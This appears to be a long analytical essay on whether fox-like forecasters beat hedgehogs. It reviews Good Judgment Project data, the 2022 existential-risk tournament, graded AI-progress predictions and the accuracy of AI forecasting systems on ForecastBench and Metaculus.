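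Mellers and her colleagues wrote that, of their three measures of thinking style, only actively open-minded thinking was significantly related to accuracy. But the hedgehog score's correlation with accuracy was nearly as strong, at 0.09 compared with 0.10. If neither measure were related to accuracy, a correlation as strong as either would appear in a sample of this size only about 1% of the time, so both effects are probably real, though tiny. Missing answers do not seem to explain why the researchers called only one of them significant, because they used the full sample when they compared hedgehog scores with need for closure.

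The paper's description of the hedgehog measure is also odd. According to its method section, forecasters answered a single question that summarised Berlin's distinction and asked them to place themselves on a scale from 1 (very fox-like) to 5 (very hedgehog-like). But the reported scores run from 1.9 to 6. The highest score is above the top of the scale, and a single question with whole-number answers can't produce a score of 1.9.

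The numbers fit another scale much better. *Survey Results*, the feedback that the Good Judgment Project sent to participants, describes a hedgehog-fox scale made up of several statements and running from 1 (fox) to 7 (hedgehog). The statements included one about finding that seemingly unpredictable events follow from deeper principles, scored as hedgehog, and one about often stepping outside one's preferred framework, scored as fox. The average on this scale was 3.81 with a standard deviation of 0.52, close to the paper's 3.82 and 0.54. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, confirm that the project used both a single question and a ten-item scale, on which answers adding up to 19 would average exactly 1.9.

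The most likely explanation is that the researchers described one measure and reported results from the other. This is an inference from the numbers, and it fits the paper's lack of a reliability figure for the measure, since the paper gives none for very short scales. If the inference is right, the direction of the result stays the same, because high scores mean "hedgehog" on both scales. But the paper also says that the average forecaster saw himself as slightly more hedgehog-like. An average of 3.82 on a seven-point scale is below the midpoint of 4, so it leans slightly towards the fox.

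### A second look at the same tournament

Atanasov and Himmelstein looked for ways to identify good forecasters before the outcomes of their predictions are known. They collected 89 correlations from 16 papers, only two of which involved a hedgehog-fox measure: the one from Tetlock's 2005 book and the 0.09 above. They report the 2005 correlation with calibration as 0.30 in one place and 0.35 in another, with foxes better calibrated. The tournament correlation was less than a third as large, but the comparison is rough because it used Brier scores, which reflect discrimination as well as calibration.

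They then analysed all four years of the Good Judgment Project, using data from 515 people who had worked alone. Among the 311 who had filled in the ten-item scale, its correlation with error was 0.08, which was not significant, and they concluded that the fox finding "did not replicate".

That is fair if replicating means finding an effect close to the original size. With 311 people, the data fit a true correlation between about −0.03 and 0.19, which excludes 0.30 but not a small advantage for foxes. The result almost exactly matches the earlier 0.09, but it should not count as independent confirmation because the two analyses draw on the same project and probably on the same scale.

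### Why the effect shrank

Tetlock's experts made their living from their opinions about politics, and the foxes' lead over the hedgehogs was widest inside their specialties. The volunteers answered questions about bird flu in China, Greek debt and the prime minister of Iraq, and presumably few had a professional theory about more than one or two of these topics. Atanasov and Himmelstein think the measure might still help identify accurate subject-matter experts.

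The way the two groups changed their minds offers some indirect support for this. Nearly all of Tetlock's experts revised their views too little when events went against them. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite work by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showing that most forecasters in the project changed their forecasts more in response to news than their starting probabilities justified. The two studies measured different things (confidence in a theory and the probability of an event), so the contrast is only suggestive. But if stubbornness hurt Tetlock's hedgehogs, it would have less chance to do harm in a group of people who change their minds too easily.

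The questions also covered shorter periods. Most of Tetlock's earlier questions looked one to five years ahead, and hedgehog experts did notably badly on the long-range ones. Over three or four months, the best answer to many questions is that little will change, so a grand theory of world politics has little to add. The volunteers had also learned how Brier scoring works and could see their scores on a leaderboard. A hedgehog who repeatedly scores badly on 95% forecasts may start saying 80%, even if his beliefs about the world haven't changed.

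The volunteers may also have been too alike for their scores to correlate much with accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of a tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140, where IQ would probably correlate little with accuracy. About two-thirds of the volunteers would have scored within roughly half a point of the average on a seven-point scale, and few were extreme hedgehogs. But part of this narrow spread probably comes from the scale itself, because someone who agrees with some hedgehog statements and disagrees with others can average near the middle, and this seems to have happened a lot.

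The scale's reliability, a measure of how closely people's answers to its different statements agree, was only 0.31, while researchers usually hope for 0.7 or more. An unreliable scale makes any real relation look weaker, and the standard correction would raise the 0.08 to about 0.14. Poor measurement could therefore explain some of the drop from 0.30, but probably less than half of it.

Eight of Tetlock's original thirteen statements came from a questionnaire on need for closure, a trait the project measured separately. The project's feedback to participants gives two examples from that scale, about being annoyed by people who cannot make up their minds and about preferring people with different opinions, and both were among Tetlock's thirteen. Need for closure correlated only 0.03 with error. The project had in effect split the old scale in two, and neither part predicted much, which counts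 against blaming the result on the new questions alone.

The original estimate of the fox advantage was probably somewhat too large, because when researchers compare many characteristics, the one that stands out usually does so partly by chance.

The published results cannot show how much each explanation contributes. A researcher could find out by giving the original thirteen statements to established experts and volunteers and scoring both groups on the same short-range and long-range questions.

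### Open-mindedness

Mellers and her colleagues had expected their three measures of thinking style to be related. But hedgehog scores correlated only −0.09 with actively open-minded thinking, so knowing whether someone was a hedgehog barely helped predict whether they said they welcomed evidence against their views. Actively open-minded thinking was therefore not just a better measure of being a fox.

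The psychologist Jonathan Baron developed the idea of actively open-minded thinking, which includes weighing new evidence against a favoured belief, spending enough time on a problem before giving up, and considering other people's opinions. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, showed how it might improve accuracy. They recruited 183 people online and showed them pictures of scattered objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, for four seconds each. Participants judged which type was most common and how many objects there were, and could look again as often as they liked before answering. Open-minded people looked more often, and people who looked more often were more accurate. Grit and the enjoyment of hard thinking did not predict accuracy on the task.

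The same pattern hardly appeared in the tournament, where open-mindedness correlated only 0.05 with updating forecasts and 0.05 with time spent on them. Perhaps nearly everyone who volunteers for two years of forecasting is willing to reconsider, since the average open-mindedness score was 5.9 out of 7.

The effect of open-mindedness has also been inconsistent since then. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a later IARPA contest that combined human and machine forecasting. Open-mindedness correlated −0.15 with error among the first season's volunteers and 0.00 among the second season's forecasters, who came from Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of −0.10 in the four years of Good Judgment Project data. Open-mindedness therefore has a slightly better record than the hedgehog score, mostly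 because more people have tested it.

### What people do, and what they say about themselves

Questionnaires about thinking style predicted accuracy poorly in Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis, and records of how people forecast predicted it much better. For the first four measures in this table, they split each person's questions into two random halves and used one half to predict accuracy on the other.

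| Measure | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Past error | +0.74 |
| Distance of first forecasts from the crowd's | +0.52 |
| Size of each update | +0.45 |
| Frequency of updates | −0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | −0.27 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Hedgehog score | +0.08 |
| Having an advanced degree | +0.01 |

People's ratings of their own expertise did not correlate with their accuracy. The best forecasters changed their minds often and in small steps, moving from 30% to 35% to 45%, while others jumped from 20% to 80%.

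People whose first forecasts were further from fifty-fifty were slightly more accurate (−0.15), because they discriminated better and were hardly any worse calibrated. The story of the fox and the hedgehog would suggest that such boldness is a fault. Most forecasters in the project were fairly well calibrated, and the best stood out mainly for their discrimination. Tetlock's hedgehogs had also given extreme probabilities, but they lacked that ability to discriminate.

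The most foxlike predictors of accuracy appear in forecasters' written explanations. Atanasov and Himmelstein report an analysis of such explanations by Christopher Karvetski and colleagues. Forecasters who weighed opposing considerations were more accurate (correlations with error of −0.20 and −0.28 in two samples), as were those who mentioned comparable past cases (−0.18 and −0.32). Tetlock similarly found in 2005 that experts who used phrases such as "on the other hand" were less overconfident.

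Fox-like reasoning may therefore predict accuracy, even though people's descriptions of themselves as foxes mostly did not. But people who write longer explanations are also more accurate, so some of what looks like balanced thinking may just be effort. These findings are also all correlations, so they do not show that forecasters would improve by using phrases like "on the other hand" in their notes. Training and teamwork remain the interventions with experimental support.

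### "Be a fox"

The fox was already famous when these results appeared. The statistician Nate Silver wrote in his 2012 bestseller *The Signal and the Noise* that "Foxes, Tetlock found, are considerably better at forecasting than hedgehogs", which was a fair summary of the evidence at the time. In March 2014 he relaunched his news site, FiveThirtyEight, with a fox as its logo. The New Republic reported that he cited newspaper columnists as examples of hedgehogs because they draw "grand conclusions" from weak evidence.

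Several critics replied that Silver was something of a hedgehog. The New Republic pointed to his 3,500-word manifesto and his confidence in Bayes' theorem, and argued that believing people should set aside their preconceptions and follow the facts is itself one big idea. Slate's *On the Origins of Foxes and Hedgehogs* (2014) also classed him as a hedgehog in Berlin's sense. The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in Mother Jones's *Can Nate Silver Monetize the Wonkosphere?* (2014), made a more useful objection. He wrote that data always need interpretation, and that an analyst who thinks otherwise is relying on a theory he has not noticed and so cannot test. On this view, a good fox needs theories as much as a hedgehog does, but has more of them and is less committed to each.

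Slate also noted that people were using the two animals to mean almost anything. Silver taught his readers that hedgehogs are bad, while management consultants told companies to find their "hedgehog concept", the one thing they should concentrate on.

The tournament did little to change the popular story about foxes and hedgehogs. Slate Star Codex's 2016 review of *Superforecasting* introduced Tetlock through the two animals, and Tetlock still used them to explain television pundits in a 2017 interview with Knowledge at Wharton. He said the tournament had put his old results "in a new light", meaning that good forecasters can be found and trained, but he did not mention how little the hedgehog score had predicted. In *Range* (2019), David Epstein went further and wrote that the project had set out to identify "the foxiest forecasters". Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that the project selected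 superforecasters only for accuracy, not for foxiness, and Epstein told them he planned to correct the sentence.

Some retellings have changed the meaning of the terms as well as the evidence. RealClearWire's *Trust the Experts* (2025), an opinion piece, defines hedgehogs as deep specialists and foxes as generalists, and cites Tetlock's research as scientific proof of the problem with hedgehogs. But Tetlock's scale measured how people think, not how narrow their field is, and his foxes forecast better inside their specialties than outside them. The article advises readers to ignore specialists, who included some of the best forecasters in the study.

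The fox's popularity may also make fox-like thinking harder to measure. Atanasov and Himmelstein suspect that once a questionnaire becomes well known, people learn which answers make them look good. This is a bigger worry for new studies than for the 2015 analysis, whose volunteers took their tests before Silver's book came out.

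## Forecasts of AI progress, 2021 to 2026

The Good Judgment Project's short-range political questions gave people with one big idea little chance to benefit from it. Forecasting AI progress should suit them better. Many people in the field hold one such idea, that AI systems become more capable at a steady rate as developers train them with more computing power. Several sets of forecasts from 2021 to 2025 have now come due, and they offer a rough check on whether people who relied on this idea did better than people who weighed many considerations.

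### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In a post with the institute, Bridget Williams reports 169 participants. Of these, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, whom researchers had picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. A sample of college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, answered some of the same questions for comparison.

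The organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, despite rewards for good arguments. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

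Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also asked about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Four of the 38 were about AI. Three concerned benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and the fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

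| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they did not foresee these results either. If the Olympiad gold is treated as a yes-or-no question on Brier's scale, where 2 is the worst possible score, a forecast of 2.3% scores 1.91 and a forecast of 8.6% scores 1.67.

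The four results are also closely related. Language models improved faster than almost everyone expected, and anyone who underestimated their pace was likely to get all four questions wrong, so the gap between the groups is closer to one disagreement than to four. The most accurate people in the Good Judgment Project were those who revised their forecasts often, but the superforecasters had no chance to do so here because forecasts were final at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

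An earlier experiment had similar results. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. The best system then solved 6.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, and the median forecast for 2025 was 52%. A Google system passed 50% in 2022. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

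### Climate technology and the overall scores

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

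The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did on all these questions, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Tetlock's hedgehogs had also predicted too much change. If specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, those whose field does progress rapidly will look far-sighted, and this may partly explain the AI experts' lead.

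Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than the college graduates, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

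The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on extinction to trust, but it found no relation between accuracy and those views. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

This should not be very surprising, because the two sides had not disagreed much about the near future, so what happens in 2025 cannot show which side is right about 2100. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise reports much more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risks.

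The questions for 2030 may separate superforecasters and domain experts a little more. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Superforecasters are not necessarily foxes

The tournament compared superforecasters with experts, not foxes with hedgehogs, so its results do not show that hedgehogs did better on AI and worse on climate technology. Superforecasters are identified by their accuracy, which in the Good Judgment Project had almost nothing to do with how foxlike people said they were. An expert is someone who knows a subject, and an expert on AI may combine engineering, economics and history when thinking about it. Karger and colleagues call the groups "specialists" and "generalists", terms that describe what people know rather than how they reason.

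In its account of the scoring, the institute groups participants by expertise, accuracy and views on long-run risk, but reports no hedgehog-fox score. The 2022 call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked applicants what they believed about existential risk. The published results therefore cannot show how foxes compared with hedgehogs. The organisers could still make the comparison by sending the participants Tetlock's thirteen statements.

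The labels might even be reversed for some people. A superforecaster who gave every question a low probability because the world usually changes slowly was relying on a single idea. It worked well on most of the 38 questions and badly on the four about AI.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions too distant for any result to embarrass them. Tetlock had said much the same of his hedgehogs. Karger and colleagues see signs of this bias in the people most worried about AI, but the superforecasters did not change their minds either.

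### Computing power as the one big idea

A better test is to look at people who openly relied on a single trend. Such trends are usually drawn on "log-linear" graphs, where one axis rises in equal steps and the other by equal multiples. Suppose a system scores 30 on some test after training with a certain amount of computing power, 40 with ten times as much, and 50 with a hundred times as much. The trend predicts a score of 60 with a thousand times as much. If developers increase their computing power tenfold every two years, a forecaster can predict from this information alone that the score will rise by 5 points a year.

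Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written up the lessons of the Good Judgment Project in 2019, used trends of this kind in his August 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a story of what would happen in AI in 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He warned that he had made up a lot of it to get enough detail, and that he expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

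He based his cost estimates on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's projections of how fast computing would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. He supposed that by 2025 better algorithms and training data would cut the computing needed for a given model tenfold, and that cheaper computing would cut the cost tenfold again. A model that would have cost a billion dollars to train in 2020 would then cost ten million.

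Kokotajlo went through the results with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of his errors in timing. The table shows selected hits and misses.

| Kokotajlo's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023: AI revenue is high enough to repay training costs of over $100 million within about a year | Correct |
| 2024: the United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | Correct, but the controls came in 2022 |
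| 2024: new factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
| 2024: AI propaganda is widespread | Mostly wrong |
| 2025: developers care more about running models for longer than about making them bigger | Correct |
| 2025: AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Happened in 2022 |
| 2026: useful AI assistants arrive | Correct |
| 2026: the internet splits into ideological territories, each with its own censorship | Wrong |

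*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is an independent attempt to grade everything Kokotajlo forecast for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 predictions fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong, although its printed totals for the partly correct or ambiguous and wrong predictions are each one too low. The fully correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader thought the technical claims had generally held up better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated the technology.

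These grades are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. One of the predictions singled out as most impressive was that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024, but Collier counts it as a miss.

Kokotajlo also used more than one idea in the essay, and a fox might have worked in much the same way. He took his figures for money and computing power from the trends. But he told Collier that he got from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves, and then to teams of AI agents, by asking at each stage what the obvious next step would be. He also adjusted Cotra's trend, because he expected costs to fall and algorithms to improve about 50% faster than she did.

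A bigger problem is that people read the essay today because so much of it came true. Cochrane's choice of Milton Friedman as his model hedgehog had the same weakness. Nobody has collected the other detailed AI forecasts of 2021 to see how they did, though Kokotajlo challenged his critics to produce a better one from that year.

Later forecasts avoid some of this problem, because they were famous before anyone knew the results. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025. They predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could, for example, order a meal, and that few people would use them. They judge this correct in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and it matches OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

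In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the trend in computing power to predict artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The wrong prediction was that open-source models, which anyone may download, would fade away. They survived because companies kept choosing to release them, and trends in computing power don't predict such choices.

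### Technical hits and political misses

In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (December 2026), Cleo Nardo writes that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by taking log-linear graphs seriously when others thought the results sounded like science fiction. Their technical forecasts mostly held up, but their forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. *AI 2027*, for example, predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other. Nardo thinks that AI's future now depends more on politics, the economy and culture. Nobody can tell from a graph whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

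The strongest evidence for this is that Kokotajlo used a similar method for the political forecasts in his 2021 essay, with much worse results. He called the propaganda and censorship he predicted "natural extensions of trends that had been ongoing for years". He told Collier that technology companies in 2021 seemed to lean left and to use their moderation rules to influence debate. He expected them to automate this and their opponents to build separate platforms in response. But the companies largely lost interest, some of them switched to supporting Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

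Still, the record provides less evidence than it appears to. Nardo lists four political and cultural predictions from 2021 that failed: the surge in propaganda, the divided internet, the censored news feeds and the power of AI to change political opinions. All four follow from the assumption that AI would transform what people read and believe, so they are no more independent than the four AI questions in the tournament. Kokotajlo also correctly predicted a major geopolitical development, the struggle over chips, though he expected it two years later than it happened.

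Political forecasts are also harder to check than forecasts of benchmark scores. For example, the people who know how much AI propaganda there is are mostly the ones producing it. Kokotajlo concedes that his forecast about propaganda was basically wrong, but he thinks it possible that the effect is as large as he predicted and nobody has noticed.

Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 essay. Kokotajlo wrote the essay alone over a weekend and looked five years ahead, while the later scenario took a team several months and looked only two years ahead. Nardo attributes the loss of precision to the growing importance of politics. That may be part of the reason, but Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers more technological changes than the earlier essay, which would also make precision harder. A forecast can also reasonably give a wide range if the forecaster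 is that uncertain.

### The 2025 survey

A survey by the website AI Digest suggests that more than a few enthusiasts saw AI progress coming, at least for 2025, though Nardo and the tournament results might leave the opposite impression. Around the start of that year, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI developments by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers with AI Digest and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

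| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

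The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, but it was well below the result on OSWorld and further below on Cybench. Two of the starting scores were soon out of date, because OpenAI's o3 raised SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and FrontierMath to 24%. Even from those higher scores, a rule of no change would have missed the four percentage results by an average of 30 points, compared with 10 for the median forecast. Individuals could not beat the no-change rule in the 2022 tournament, but it would have done badly here, which shows how much a forecaster's apparent skill depends on the mix of questions.

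The forecasters did less well on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

The revenue error shows that extending a trend can fail even for something one can count. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had been doing. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, which was far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. On Cybench, by contrast, Epoch AI thinks that some respondents went wrong by not extending the existing trend. They reasoned that the test was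 hard, or that companies would not want to advertise a model's skill at hacking.

Forecasters also answered questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. The median forecast for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was 30%, and that rating rose too. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025.

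This survey is not a good comparison of people who rely on one big idea with people who draw on many, because most of the respondents already expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. The median forecast of a large group also has an advantage over any individual's. But the respondents disagreed about how soon such machines would arrive. Those who expected them by 2030 tended to make bolder benchmark forecasts, yet the two groups scored about equally well overall, with a slight and statistically insignificant lead for those who expected a longer wait. A person's general outlook did little to predict their accuracy, as Tetlock had found with his experts' political views.

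### When a single trend should work

A trend is most reliable when it has one main cause and frequent measurements would quickly show if it stopped. Trends in AI benchmark scores come close to this. Developers keep adding computing power, and they test new models on the same problems every few months. Forecasters usually have to predict the best score by any model, which makes the task easier still, because the best score never goes down and a rival's model may do well even if one company's disappoints.

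Political outcomes often depend on a few people, any of whom can upset the forecast. If a prediction requires five independent decisions to go the expected way, and each has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. People also react to trends they dislike. If a platform censors more, an opponent of censorship may buy it, as Musk bought Twitter. The problems used to test AI models, by contrast, don't get harder when more models solve them.

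Extrapolation rules beat Tetlock's experts on political and economic questions, so trends do not always fail in politics. But those rules extended recorded trends, such as economic growth. Many of Nardo's questions have no such record, and Kokotajlo's forecast of a divided internet extended an impression of where public life was heading. Where a record exists, extending it may still beat an expert's opinion, even if both forecasts are poor.

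Technical trends have limits. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, and some forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they expected them to climb to about 90% and level off. Progress may also have more than one driver. According to a passage in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra's elaborate model of when transformative AI would arrive depended on one or two numbers, and her estimate of algorithmic progress was wrong enough to spoil the result. Computing power also depends on politics, since a conflict over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips.

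Forecasters also have to choose which trend to extend. Kokotajlo complained to Collier that economists dismiss the idea of growth above 10% a year because it has never happened. He argued that the growth rate itself has risen over the long run, so one could just as well expect it to rise again. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history, someone who predicted that no industrial revolution was about to begin would have been right.

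## AI systems as forecasters, 2024 to 2026

Developers were also building AI systems to forecast other events. The early results were poor. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), Schoenegger and Park tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions from a live tournament in 2023, and its forecasts were not significantly more accurate than answering 50% every time. By the summer of 2026, the best systems were roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters.

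These systems are relevant to the argument about foxes because a researcher can change how one works and run it again, which Tetlock could not do with his experts.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters combine a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, with a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a fixed series of steps.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots that differ mainly in which model they use. According to Metaculus, each bot searches for news about a question and passes a summary to the model. The model must then write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No, and one way it could be Yes. Its instructions include a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The bot collects five forecasts this way and submits a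 combined figure.

More ambitious systems divide the work into steps. Cassi AI's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, generates sub-questions, searches for material on each, and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another reads their reasoning and produces the final number. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that adds a final statistical correction for poor calibration.

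Averaging a model's forecasts reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they share. If the right answer is 30% but the model's answers are scattered between 30% and 50%, their average will be about 40%. Mixing different models can help if their biases differ. The maker of the best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament included xAI's Grok because its forecasts correlated less with those of the other models.

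In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, the goal of a new philanthropic project. The system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Its reasons included the 200 or more viruses that cause colds, the length of drug trials, and people's reluctance to use a nasal spray every day against a mild illness. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2040, and forecasters who read the same evidence may all make the same mistake.

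### How foxlike the method is

Much of this resembles what Tetlock's foxes did. The systems draw on many sources, consider how each answer could come true, and average several estimates. Metaculus's reminder about the status quo also guards against predicting too much change, the hedgehogs' main fault.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do the analysis, and so base almost every part of a forecast on explicit base rates. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

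It is less clear that foxlike habits make the systems accurate. Tetlock and Mellers helped test this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), which compared the same models under different instructions. Some prompts told the model it was a superforecaster, and others told it to start from a base rate, look for analogies or consider counterfactuals. Most prompts made little difference. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, and asking for Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts noticeably worse.

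The choice of model seems to matter more. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its spring 2026 tournament and tested how 33 features correlated with a bot's score. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation (0.42), but none of the features was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Metaculus also ran eight models in two versions each, and the version that reasoned more outscored the standard one every time. In the Good Judgment Project, people who spent longer on a question were also more accurate.

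Research may also help. Drawing partly on the survey, Metaculus advises bot makers to work more on how their bots gather information than on how they reason. The scaffold may also have become more important. Metaculus's best simple bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The model may explain part of that drop, because the simple bot used GPT-5.1 and most of its strongest rivals used GPT-5.4.

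In the spring, teams of two to ten top bots did better than the best bot alone, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. One would expect the same of a human fox who weighted bad opinions as heavily as good ones.

The systems forecast in a foxlike way, but there is little evidence that this is why they are accurate. The largest gains seem to come from stronger models, which developers built largely by pursuing the single idea that AI improves with more computing power.

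### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, the answers cannot be in a model's training data. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, while a program generates the "dataset" questions by filling in templates with figures from databases, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts.

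In October 2025 superforecasters were still more accurate than AI models. *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101 on the halved scale, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. It also reported that Nate Silver, who had put a fox on his website, expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

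Cowen was much closer. Alur and colleagues reported matching superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2025, and in July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity. For the leading one, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equality or with a small lead for either side.

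AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The institute put more emphasis on the market questions, which often concern one-off events with no past data to consult. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on those questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the importance of this. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are reasonable. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are questions about data. A system can also do well on market questions by repeating the market's price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

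The human forecasts in the comparison are also out of date. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, on different questions, and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with today's systems. It planned a new round for the autumn of 2026.

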